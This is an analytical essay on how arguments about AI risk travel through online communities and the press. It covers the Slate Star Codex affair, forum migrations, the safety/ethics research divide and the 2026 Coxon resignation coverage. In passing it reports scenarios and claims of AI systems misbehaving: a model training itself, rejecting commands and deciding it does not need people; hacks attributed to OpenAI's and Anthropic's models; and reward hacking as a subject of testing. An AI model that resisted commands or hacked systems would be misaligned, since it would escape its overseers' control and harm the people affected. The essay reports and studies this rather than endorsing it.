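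The loss of casual members has a technical cause. The Motte, a forum that grew out of Slate Star Codex's "Culture War" thread, left Reddit for its own site in 2022. Its administrator, ZorbaTHut, writes that copying the user database was "not technically feasible". Every member had to find the new site and register again. The place a group leaves may change too. In *Community fission*, a class talk about popular forums that quit Reddit, Reagle asks what happens both there and at the new site.

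### The Slate Star Codex affair

Early in 2020 the *New York Times* was planning an article about Slate Star Codex, a blog that a psychiatrist wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. Alexander wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the original pitch concerned his early warnings about the coronavirus, but that the newspaper also meant to print his real name. He objected that patients who read his daily thoughts would form too personal a relationship with him, and that strangers might stalk or attack him. When the newspaper insisted, he deleted the blog and posted a protest in its place.

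By Alexander's count, 513,000 people read the protest. His supporters included Steven Pinker, his opponent in 2026. Alexander quit his job to keep his employer out of the dispute, and early in 2021 he started Astral Codex Ten on the newsletter service Substack under his full name, Scott Siskind. The *Times* published its article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", that February.

The reporter Cade Metz presented the blog as "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" (quoted in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*). He argued that the public should understand this psyche because technology companies' decisions affect millions of people. He described a community that valued free speech and attracted an unusually wide range of people, including white supremacists. Sad anon, from the blog's Reddit forum, would have recognised that description. Reason concedes that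 anyone could already find the blogger's real name through Google, although a patient was much more likely to see it in a national newspaper.

Alexander thinks the newspaper misrepresented him in retaliation for the protest. His strongest example is a sentence that said he had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" and also mentioned Murray's claims about race and IQ. In the post it referred to, Alexander agrees with Murray about a guaranteed income for poor people whom retraining won't help. Whatever he thinks about race, the post doesn't support the meaning most readers would take from that sentence. He also complained that Metz described him as comparing "some feminists" to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. He had meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people, and years before the article he had crossed out the line and asked readers to stop quoting it out of context.

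These examples are evidence of poor reporting but not of revenge. Alexander's case for revenge rests on the timing and on warnings from unnamed people "in the know". Outside critics disagree about the motive. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls the article a "lazy hit piece" and suspects the *Times* resents losing its power to decide what people may say. The essay *The Framers and the Framed* agrees that the newspaper shouldn't have named Alexander and that it misrepresented his blog, but dismisses talk of a hit job as "silly and conspiratorial". It quotes Elizabeth Spiers, who defended the newspaper and thought its staff were "not thinking about Scott or the site at all".

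The essay attributes the errors in Metz's story to framing. A former *Times* editor recalled that reporters there looked for stories to fit a narrative their editors had already chosen, whereas editors at the *Los Angeles Times* started by asking reporters what they had heard. A reporter who expects an internet subculture to feed racism and sexism will notice whatever fits that expectation. This explanation is more plausible than revenge because it accounts for the errors without requiring malice, but one editor's memories of other stories can't show how Metz's story came about.

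The affair gave rationalists a grievance to cite when reporters contacted them. *Reason* reports that Alexander's readers bombarded Metz with complaints, although Alexander later asked them not to cause Metz any trouble. Gideon Lewis-Kraus had also criticised the community, in the *New Yorker* in 2020, but *The Framers and the Framed* reports that most of the blog's readers considered his article fair. Relations with the *Times* continued, and in 2025 one of its columnists wrote about *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander helped to write.

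Alexander seems to have lost few committed readers when he moved to Substack. About 7,000 people used to answer the old blog's annual survey, and nearly 6,000 answered its successor's in 2025, though both surveys are voluntary and newcomers may have replaced people who left. Slate Star Codex had always had its own website, so it relied less than a Reddit forum on people finding it by chance. Being named changed his position more than moving did. As the essay points out, a *Times* article can determine what people, including other reporters, find first when they search for its subject.

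### SneerClub leaves Reddit and comes back

SneerClub depended on a shared platform, Reddit. Morris (2023) reported in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* that moderators closed nearly 7,200 Reddit forums on 12 June 2023 to protest new charges for some outside apps. SneerClub's members set up on awful.systems that year, and the timing suggests the dispute prompted the move.

The awful.systems community didn't try to rebuild a large audience. The site's software lets people with accounts on other servers read and post, so connecting to a big network could have brought in many strangers. When Meta's network Threads began making such connections in late 2023, an awful.systems administrator who goes by self opposed any connection to it in *now that threads is starting to federate*, hoping the site would stay "small enough to serve our regulars" and be inhospitable to bigots.

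The new forum had 969 subscribers in autumn 2024, 1,166 the following summer and 1,247 in April 2026, an increase of 29% in about a year and a half. These counts leave out people who read without signing up. They also begin more than a year after the move and can't show how many members stayed behind.

People are less likely to come across a forum by chance when it has its own site than when it is on Reddit. One newcomer, who found SneerClub by searching for "effective altruism", had used Reddit for about ten years without seeing the forum. The same search on Reddit today won't find posts on awful.systems. A reader who was considering a career in AI research might also never have met a sneerer if the forum had been on a separate site.

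But SneerClub members were posting on Reddit again by 2024. One joked that if Reddit was going to sell its data to Google, they might as well "flood the zone with sludge". The Reddit forum is now listed as "our twin" in the awful.systems sidebar, and members copy posts between the two. SneerClub therefore has both a small site for regulars and a public forum where newcomers can find it, which leaves it much less isolated than a complete move would have.

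### From Twitter to Mastodon and Bluesky

Rationalists, ethics critics, accelerationists and reporters once shared Twitter. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Shiffman (2025) argues that Musk's changes to moderation let conspiracy theories and harassment flourish, with much of the harassment aimed at academics who are not white men. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, left for Bluesky partly because X, as Twitter is now called, had sued researchers who studied its effects on society.

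Scientists left Twitter slowly. In a survey of nearly 9,200 scientists in the summer of 2023, more than half had reduced the time they spent there, but fewer than 7% had stopped using it. Most academics who tried Mastodon early on didn't keep posting. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist, said of the alternatives before Bluesky that "the community was too small". Bluesky did better after the American election of November 2024. In one week that month, daily posts about neuroscience there were more than 400% above October's level, according to The Transmitter's *‘Huge influx’ of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky*.

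There is little evidence about AI ethics researchers in particular. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, runs its own Mastodon server, and Blockchain News' *Timnit Gebru Expresses Desire to Transition from Twitter to Alternative Platforms* (2025) reports that she wanted to leave Twitter (now X) for Mastodon and Bluesky. She announced this on Twitter, more than two years after Musk bought it. Accelerationists still gather mainly on X, and Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread there in September 2026. These cases are consistent with critics leaving while their opponents stayed, but they don't show how many critics left, how many opponents stayed, or how many people post in both places.

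Reporters may have moved less than the people they write about. In Fortune's *Leaving X can be a rewarding experience* (2023), a journalist said he would now post only on Bluesky and Mastodon but keep his X account because his job required him to look at the site occasionally. According to the headline, nobody was matching Twitter's ideological diversity. If many reporters do the same, arguments on X still have a good chance of reaching them, while critics who have left depend on reporters also checking Bluesky.

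### How news about AI spread on Bluesky

Bluesky has groups of accounts that promote AI as well as groups that oppose it. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) identified these groups through starter packs, which are lists of accounts that users recommend following. Only 8.9% of the accounts on the pro-AI lists and 3.9% of those on the anti-AI lists also appeared on the lists for AI researchers.

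They then studied how each group took up the news about DeepSeek R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app ranked above ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. The researchers counted a user as engaged for 24 hours after any post that mentioned DeepSeek.

A user might start posting because of outside news or because accounts they follow are already posting. To measure the direct effect of the news, Huynh and colleagues looked at users who followed nobody currently engaged, and compared how often they started posting on 27 January with an estimate for a quiet period. For spread within a group, they borrowed the reproduction number from epidemiology:

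R₀ = (β / γ) × λ

Here β is the rate at which an engaged account draws in a follower, γ is the rate at which users drop the subject, and λ measures how strongly the group's pattern of follows can amplify activity. Interest can grow through the network when the expression is above 1, and dies out below 1 unless outside news keeps it going.

| Measure | Pro-AI accounts | Anti-AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
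| Accounts in the network | 349 | 588 |
| Share that posted about DeepSeek | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| Direct response compared with a quiet period | 111.7 times | 109.6 times |
| Reproduction number at the peak | 1.806 | 1.084 |
| Days from the news to the peak | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Pro-AI and anti-AI accounts reacted to the news almost equally strongly, so the anti-AI accounts were not cut off from it. Afterward, pro-AI accounts kept passing the subject among themselves, while anti-AI accounts barely kept it going. About half of this difference comes from who follows whom, and the rest from how readily accounts took up the subject from each other.

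These estimates have no margins of error and concern a single event. Starter packs favour prominent accounts. The model also counts people who return to a subject as new participants, which made it overestimate the number of participants in one group by a factor of 2.39. More importantly, Huynh and colleagues modelled each group's network separately, so they didn't measure how often supporters and opponents of AI read one another. They also had no data from X. To find out whether leaving Twitter separated the audiences, researchers would need to know whom people read before and after they left, and to compare them with similar people who stayed.

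### Two research fields

Where researchers publish can also separate them. Ethics researchers have FAccT and a sister conference, AIES, while safety researchers often publish on laboratory websites and forums. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped who wrote papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled each paper using keywords, then each author by their papers.

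In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same field. If two groups of equal size chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-author links separated one author from another. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were within five links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

They also conclude that a few people connect the two fields, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration arises because a few prolific authors dominate any such network. The labels are also rough. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, so they probably knew something of both subjects. Co-authorship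 also doesn't show whose work people read.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what the papers say about the other field and distinguished four ways of dealing with it. In radical confrontation, writers try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss it. In compartmentalised coexistence, they acknowledge it politely and carry on separately. In critical bridging, they set out the disagreements and look for problems to work on together.

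A language model scored each of the 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. It classed 95.4% of them as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were more common in safety papers.

"Disengagement" is a misleading name for most of that 95.4%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who writes about a bug in a training method may have no reason to mention that field. The share of confrontational papers is more informative. It is below one in a hundred, so anyone who knows the two fields mainly from their quarrels on social media will overestimate how much of their work is about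 each other. Researchers in both fields also worry about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance.

These counts don't explain why the fields are separate. Hostility could keep researchers from working together, but so could training, funding and the habit of writing with nearby colleagues. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to explanations other than hostility. It draws on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, mostly recruited through a conference that brings safety and ethics together. Those with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to value research with human participants less. Participants most often cited time, money and access to participants as obstacles to such research. The gap therefore persists even among researchers who chose to attend a shared venue.

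### Climate arguments on a single platform

Opponents can also avoid one another while using the same platform. Hywel Williams and colleagues studied climate activists and sceptics on Twitter in *Network analysis reveals open forums and echo chambers in social media discussions of climate change* (2015). Most users interacted only with people who shared their view. Users in mixed communities were less likely to hold strongly polarised opinions but more likely to be unpleasant to those who disagreed. The study can't show whether mixing moderated their opinions or whether moderate people were more willing to mix.

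*Growing polarization around climate change on social media* (Falkenberg et al., 2022) examined Twitter discussion of the annual UN climate conferences from 2014 to 2021. Polarisation was low until 2019, then rose sharply at the 2021 Glasgow conference, mainly because right-wing users had become much more active. This was before Musk bought the site. If the AI debate follows the same course, X could divide into hostile audiences even if every ethics critic returned.

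Contact with opponents doesn't necessarily soften people's views either. In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats who followed a conservative one didn't change detectably. But politicians and commentators wrote many of those messages, and a stranger's patient answer to a question may have a different effect, as it did for the would-be AI researcher on SneerClub.

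## How an argument reaches journalists: the 2026 Coxon resignation and the wider record

Most people who read about AI in the news don't follow the accounts where rationalists, ethics critics and accelerationists argue. They usually hear about an argument only if a reporter considers it newsworthy.

### What makes a story

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed that an event is more likely to become news if it is unexpected, bad, connected with powerful people and easy to describe as the actions of particular individuals. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list for British media in *What is News?* (2017), and their version includes conflict, exclusives and whether readers are likely to share the story online.

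The argument for extinction risk does badly on most of these tests. It describes a process with no fixed date and no named people, and Yudkowsky was already making versions of it in the 2000s. A resignation is a new event that sets an employee against an employer, and the employee has an age, a background and something to lose. A reporter who can't judge whether a machine would resist being switched off can also still accurately report that someone who builds such machines fears it would.

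Journalists can also profile people harmed by present AI systems, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested in front of his daughters. But a hundredth wrongful arrest would be less newsworthy than the first, even though a hundred such arrests would be worse for the city.

Reporters who rely on departing insiders also get a skewed sample. Employees who see no danger have no reason to resign over it, so these reporters hear almost entirely from those who are worried.

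### False balance

Reporters who can't tell which expert is right often quote one from each side. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined this practice in climate change coverage, using a random sample of 636 articles that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* published between 1988 and 2002. Of these, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% covered only the human contribution, and about 6% covered only doubts about it.

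Scientists were far less divided than that, so a reader of these newspapers would have thought the question much more open than it was. When Maxwell Boykoff repeated the analysis for 2003 to 2006, he found that coverage in American newspapers had moved much closer to the scientists' view by the end of the period.

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (2019), Alexander Petersen, Emmanuel Vincent and Anthony Westerling compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists across about 100,000 media items. The contrarians appeared in 49% more items, though other researchers cited the scientists far more often. In a selection of 30 mainstream outlets, the two groups appeared about equally often, so most of the contrarians' advantage came from blogs and smaller sites. The way the groups were chosen biases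 the comparison, because Petersen and colleagues found many of the contrarians on lists of people already known for speaking publicly and chose the scientists for their citations.

Experts are divided on the risk of extinction from AI, so quoting both sides is not "false balance". A reporter who quoted only Hinton, or only LeCun, would mislead readers more than one who quoted both. Petersen and colleagues' question about visibility applies better here, but AI has no good equivalent of their citation counts, because citations in machine learning are a poor guide to who forecasts well.

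### AI in the news before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, news about AI was mostly about products. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about a company's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

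Coverage in American newspapers was similar. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho read 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and 2018 for *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019). Business and technology were the main subjects, and reporters wrote about AI's benefits more often than its risks.

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund collected 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They used software to identify who was doing what in more than 49,000 sentences. Coverage rose about tenfold after the release. Experts and political leaders became more prominent, and writers associated AI more closely with danger.

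British headlines from early 2023 support the same conclusion. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) sorted 671 of them by theme in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, and the largest group warned of impending danger.

These studies used different outlets and methods, so their percentages don't form a single trend. Ryazanov and colleagues made a like-for-like comparison, but their second six-month period also included the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, so their results can't separate alarm caused by using a chatbot from alarm caused by hearing experts worry. "Danger" in these studies covers much more than extinction, including student cheating and job losses.

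### Coxon's seven posts

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British former mathematics student, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

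The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the *Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary embargo, in which a newspaper gets an interview early and agrees when to publish.

The exclusive, which To Vima reprinted, has nearly everything on Harcup and O'Neill's list. Its reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, had an insider who spoke vividly. Coxon told him it was "kind of insane" that such work took place on engineers' MacBooks in San Francisco rather than in "a bunker in the desert", like the Manhattan Project. Ramkumar connected the resignation to recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and to Anthropic's upcoming public share sale.

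Anthropic employees began to agree with Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the posting times recorded in X's post numbers. As a result, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentioned three researchers rather than one in its opening sentence.

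Politicians joined in on Wednesday. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted to pause AI development, posted that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a piece for public relations staff. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

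Coxon gave interviews, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei wanted companies to slow their progress without halting it, while Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

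News outlets reported the growing audience as part of the story. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits* gave the Daily Wire's conservative readers an audience figure the next morning, and Forlini (2026) gave one in *Fortune* the following afternoon.

| Date in September 2026 | Views of the first post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, 8–9 | nearly 76 million | ContentGrip |
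| Morning of the 9th | 86 million | Harding |
| Later on the 9th | over 115 million | Axios |
| Afternoon of the 10th | over 150 million | Forlini |
| 13th | 169 million | paddo |

The Associated Press mistakenly wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person who scrolls past a post three times can add three views. The number of people was certainly smaller, but nobody outside X can say by how much. A large view count also attracts press coverage, which brings more views, so the later figures partly measure the press's interest.

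### Why this resignation spread

Earlier departures had attracted much less attention. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings about AI risk to matches dropped on damp ground, which smouldered within their own community and went out. In his account, the ground dried during 2026 as the Hugging Face hack and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led people outside the industry to think they should pay attention, and Coxon then dropped another match. Lambert adds that fear is the simplest story to tell, and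 he believes nobody, including Coxon, expected news of the resignation to spread so far.

Lichtenberg thinks a different grievance had prepared the public. Polls in February and March 2026 showed American opinion turning against data centres, and by September 77% of respondents to one survey were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst of it. The timing fits this explanation and the one based on the hacks equally well, and neither Lichtenberg nor Lambert has evidence about why anyone shared the post.

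paddo gives the credit to Coxon's colleagues. Earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, whereas this time Hubinger and others confirmed that they shared the fear. This probably helped to make the story last. It can't easily explain the start, because the *Journal* had chosen the story before any colleague had said a word.

paddo also says that safety researchers had been resigning with the same message for two years, but the messages weren't the same. Leike complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sharma's letter, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*, was cryptic and covered "a whole series of interconnected crises", from bioterrorism to flattering chatbots. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by a particular date. A headline writer had much less work to do.

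Coxon's resignation can be compared with the July letter, in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Coxon signed it too, alongside people with far more authority. The letter came after the first hacks, when warnings about AI could already spread fairly easily. But its request was moderate, and signing it didn't mean leaving the industry. Ramkumar said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that he thought Coxon's story got wide attention mainly because Coxon was quitting the industry.

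Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, and so repeat it more. Small accidents can start a cascade, whether the claim is true or false. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs in separate online "worlds" where they could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but the same song could be a hit in one world and ordinary in another. If posts behave like songs, Coxon's needed to be good to reach 169 million views, but an equally good post might have received far fewer.

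### What the coverage left out

The first reports contained little argument about whether Coxon was right. Ramkumar's exclusive includes Altman, Coxon and OpenAI's chief scientist, all of them worried, and nobody who thinks extinction unlikely. The Associated Press gave one sentence to sceptics, who suspect that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. On PBS, Ramkumar reported a similar charge from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI and calls such warnings regulatory capture.

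The only doubts about the danger in those reports were about people's motives. The reports did not mention that scientists such as LeCun reject the argument itself. Two days later, Lambert addressed the substance of the argument in his newsletter, which has a much smaller audience than the *Journal*. He thinks AI will speed up research much less than people at the laboratories expect, because it remains weak at intuition and because organisations are slow. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes attacks on infrastructure and engineered diseases seriously.

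News coverage also gave little space to the reasons behind the fear. Geoff Bennett, the PBS presenter, asked what chain of events people had in mind, and Ramkumar explained in under a minute that a model might train itself, learn to reject commands and decide that it didn't need people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. These percentages had circulated on LessWrong for years, together with long disputes about how to reach them, but the news coverage left out the disputes.

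Forlini complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do. Many readers came away with the same impression, but Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban in the sixth of his seven posts. The view counts in the table are for the first post, so they don't show how many people saw the sixth.

### Sincere insider or product of a movement

People deciding whether to believe Coxon soon began asking who he was. Lambert considers him genuine and reports that established researchers who knew Coxon vouched for him. Other people tried to discredit Coxon using his account's metadata and details of his personal life, and Lambert calls these attempts unhelpful.

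Giving up shares is good evidence of sincerity, since it costs money. Ramkumar overstated this when he told PBS that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", because Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. But a slowdown would probably make those shares less valuable, so they give him a reason to keep quiet. A better objection is that Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic, which is long enough to hear colleagues' opinions but not to watch many decisions about safety. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was predicting that pressure would make it do so.

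Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, saw Coxon as the product of a movement. There is some basis for this, since a later *Journal* profile reported that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles. Gebru and Torres place Goertzel himself in the TESCREAL bundle for his manifesto on Cosmism.

Coxon's background affects how much his colleagues' agreement should count, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. If he, Hubinger and others all learned the argument from the same blogs and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Lambert, who shares few of their conclusions, writes that many employees of the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He also notes that they were among the first to bet on AI's progress and have repeatedly been right. Neither observation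 affects Coxon's claim about what executives say in private, because he was a witness and colleagues who still worked there backed him up.

The media critic Jeff Jarvis went further, describing Coxon in an email to the reporters as a member of "a cult of eugenicists". The phrase condenses the TESCREAL argument and omits Gebru and Torres's concession that many people working towards AGI don't hold the views they criticise. It also applies a disputed history of a movement to one man, whose thread was about AI companies. By writing to reporters, Jarvis was also trying to influence which sources they would treat as legitimate, which is a clear example of boundary work.

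Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* was less solemn. The headline treated Coxon as a joke, but the reporter noted a point in his favour, that he wouldn't profit from a higher valuation for Anthropic.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, tried to judge the community and its argument separately. He began his article for the site, *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, by admitting that he didn't know enough to settle how dangerous AI was. He thought effective altruism's basic advice was almost impossible to disagree with, but he called the popular versions of the wider set of ideas "absurd and nonsensical" and said that finding so many doomers among their followers gave him "a lot of pause". Still, he added that people can't conclude from the absurdity of those ideas that AI is fine.

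That is the right inference, and few people drew it so explicitly. Marshall still had to decide whom to trust, and if a community's other beliefs seemed foolish to him, he had some reason to discount its judgement on AI. But he should discount it less when people outside the community say the same thing about AI, as Hinton and Bengio do.

### The publicist

Conservative media were suspicious early. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) told Townhall readers on 10 September that the story had become "a lot more complicated". The same day, Lambert wrote that he suspected Coxon had told AI safety groups of his plans and asked them to spread the thread, which he called normal practice. Joe Rogan's popular podcast had also released an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo on the day Coxon posted his thread, which made the events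 look like one well-run campaign. Lambert concluded that it was "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign.

Pirate Wires then claimed that a public relations firm, DEY., had booked Coxon's interviews. Coxon had denied having outside help. In a RedState article on 25 September, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, Smith (2026) presented the firm's involvement as contradicting that denial.

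Whether it is one depends on what Coxon was denying and when the firm started work. If he wrote the thread alone and accepted help only after it had drawn 76 million views and many interview requests, he could truthfully say that nobody had helped him with the thread. If a firm was already working for him when he denied it, he misled people. That would matter more for Coxon than for most campaigners, because readers have to take his word about private conversations. Hubinger's estimate and the hacks would be less affected, since they don't depend on his word.

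Such firms also book interviews for authors, charities and AI companies, so the practice alone is weak evidence of whether a client is sincere.

The outlets had their own interests. Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, has worked for many years at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, which has put money into OpenAI. His publication had earlier mocked Gebru, so it is hostile to AI's critics on both sides. RedState and Townhall belong to the same conservative media group, and Coxon's most prominent ally in the Senate was Sanders, a socialist. The *Journal* had reasons to lean the other way, because a newspaper benefits if the source of its exclusive is important. These interests help explain why one newsroom looked for a publicist while another looked for more worried researchers, but they don't make any of the reports false.

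### Cults and violence

Before Jarvis used the word "cult", many reporters had already applied it to the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. In January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont with two people connected to the group. Reporters soon linked the group to six deaths in three states. Several of its members had spent time among rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area and shared their interest in AI and decision theory.

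The Zizians had also fallen out with other rationalists years earlier. In 2019 police arrested four Zizians after they blocked the way to a Californian retreat for people connected with a rationalist training organisation. The phrase "rationalist cult" therefore described the group's origins fairly well but was misleading about its relations with other rationalists. A reader who saw only the headline could easily suspect people the Zizians regarded as enemies.

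Vivid cases tend to make a problem seem more serious. In a 1994 experiment, Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann gave people different versions of a magazine report on carjacking. People who read about victims being killed came to think carjacking was a more serious problem than those who read about milder cases, even though carjackers rarely kill their victims. News about a community has a similar effect when it covers only violent members.

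A second case was closer to the AI debate. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI. Transformer reported that he had also posted 34 messages over about two years in a public chat run by the campaign group PauseAI.

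PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack", and people who work on AI safety also quickly condemned it. Approval came mostly from outside these groups. Instagram users, many using their full names, asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. Within 48 hours, police had arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, so an anti-AI chat group can explain only part of that weekend's violence.

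Suspicion of campaigners is sometimes justified. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, a former television producer, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the laboratories shut. Transformer's essay also describes how a hypothetical young man, convinced that AI will kill everyone, might come to see arson as the lesser evil.

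But it points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives we would expect if such messages reliably made people violent. A political organisation may even give angry people an alternative to violence. One suspect can't settle whether warnings about AI make people violent. Still, anyone writing about him could quote 34 messages from PauseAI's server, while members who had posted there and hurt nobody were not newsworthy.

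## Is public alarm spontaneous or paid for?

Jacob Coxon's critics suspected that a publicist was behind his interviews. Ten months earlier, in November 2025, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had made a much larger accusation on X, that Americans distrusted AI because rich donors had paid for propaganda against it. He called the donors and the groups they support the "Doomer Industrial Complex", echoing President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex".

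### A billion dollars

Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic* and has spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk. The map has hundreds of entries, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, according to Eva Roytburg's Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Weiss-Blatt traced much of the organisations' money to four donors connected with effective altruism: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. By her count, they have given more than $1 billion. By far the largest share came from Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one".

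Her total covers money for studying existential risk as well as for reducing it, so it includes both the salaries of people who test models for reward hacking and the cost of advertisements about extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million, about a third of the billion. The two figures may not cover the same years or grants, but Sacks's term "propaganda money" is a poor description of a sum that includes so much research.

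An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that public argument is only a small part of the work needed. He thinks most concrete progress comes from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes on things like export controls and company safety policies. His account counts against the idea of a billion-dollar publicity campaign, but it fits rather well with Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement works from the top down.

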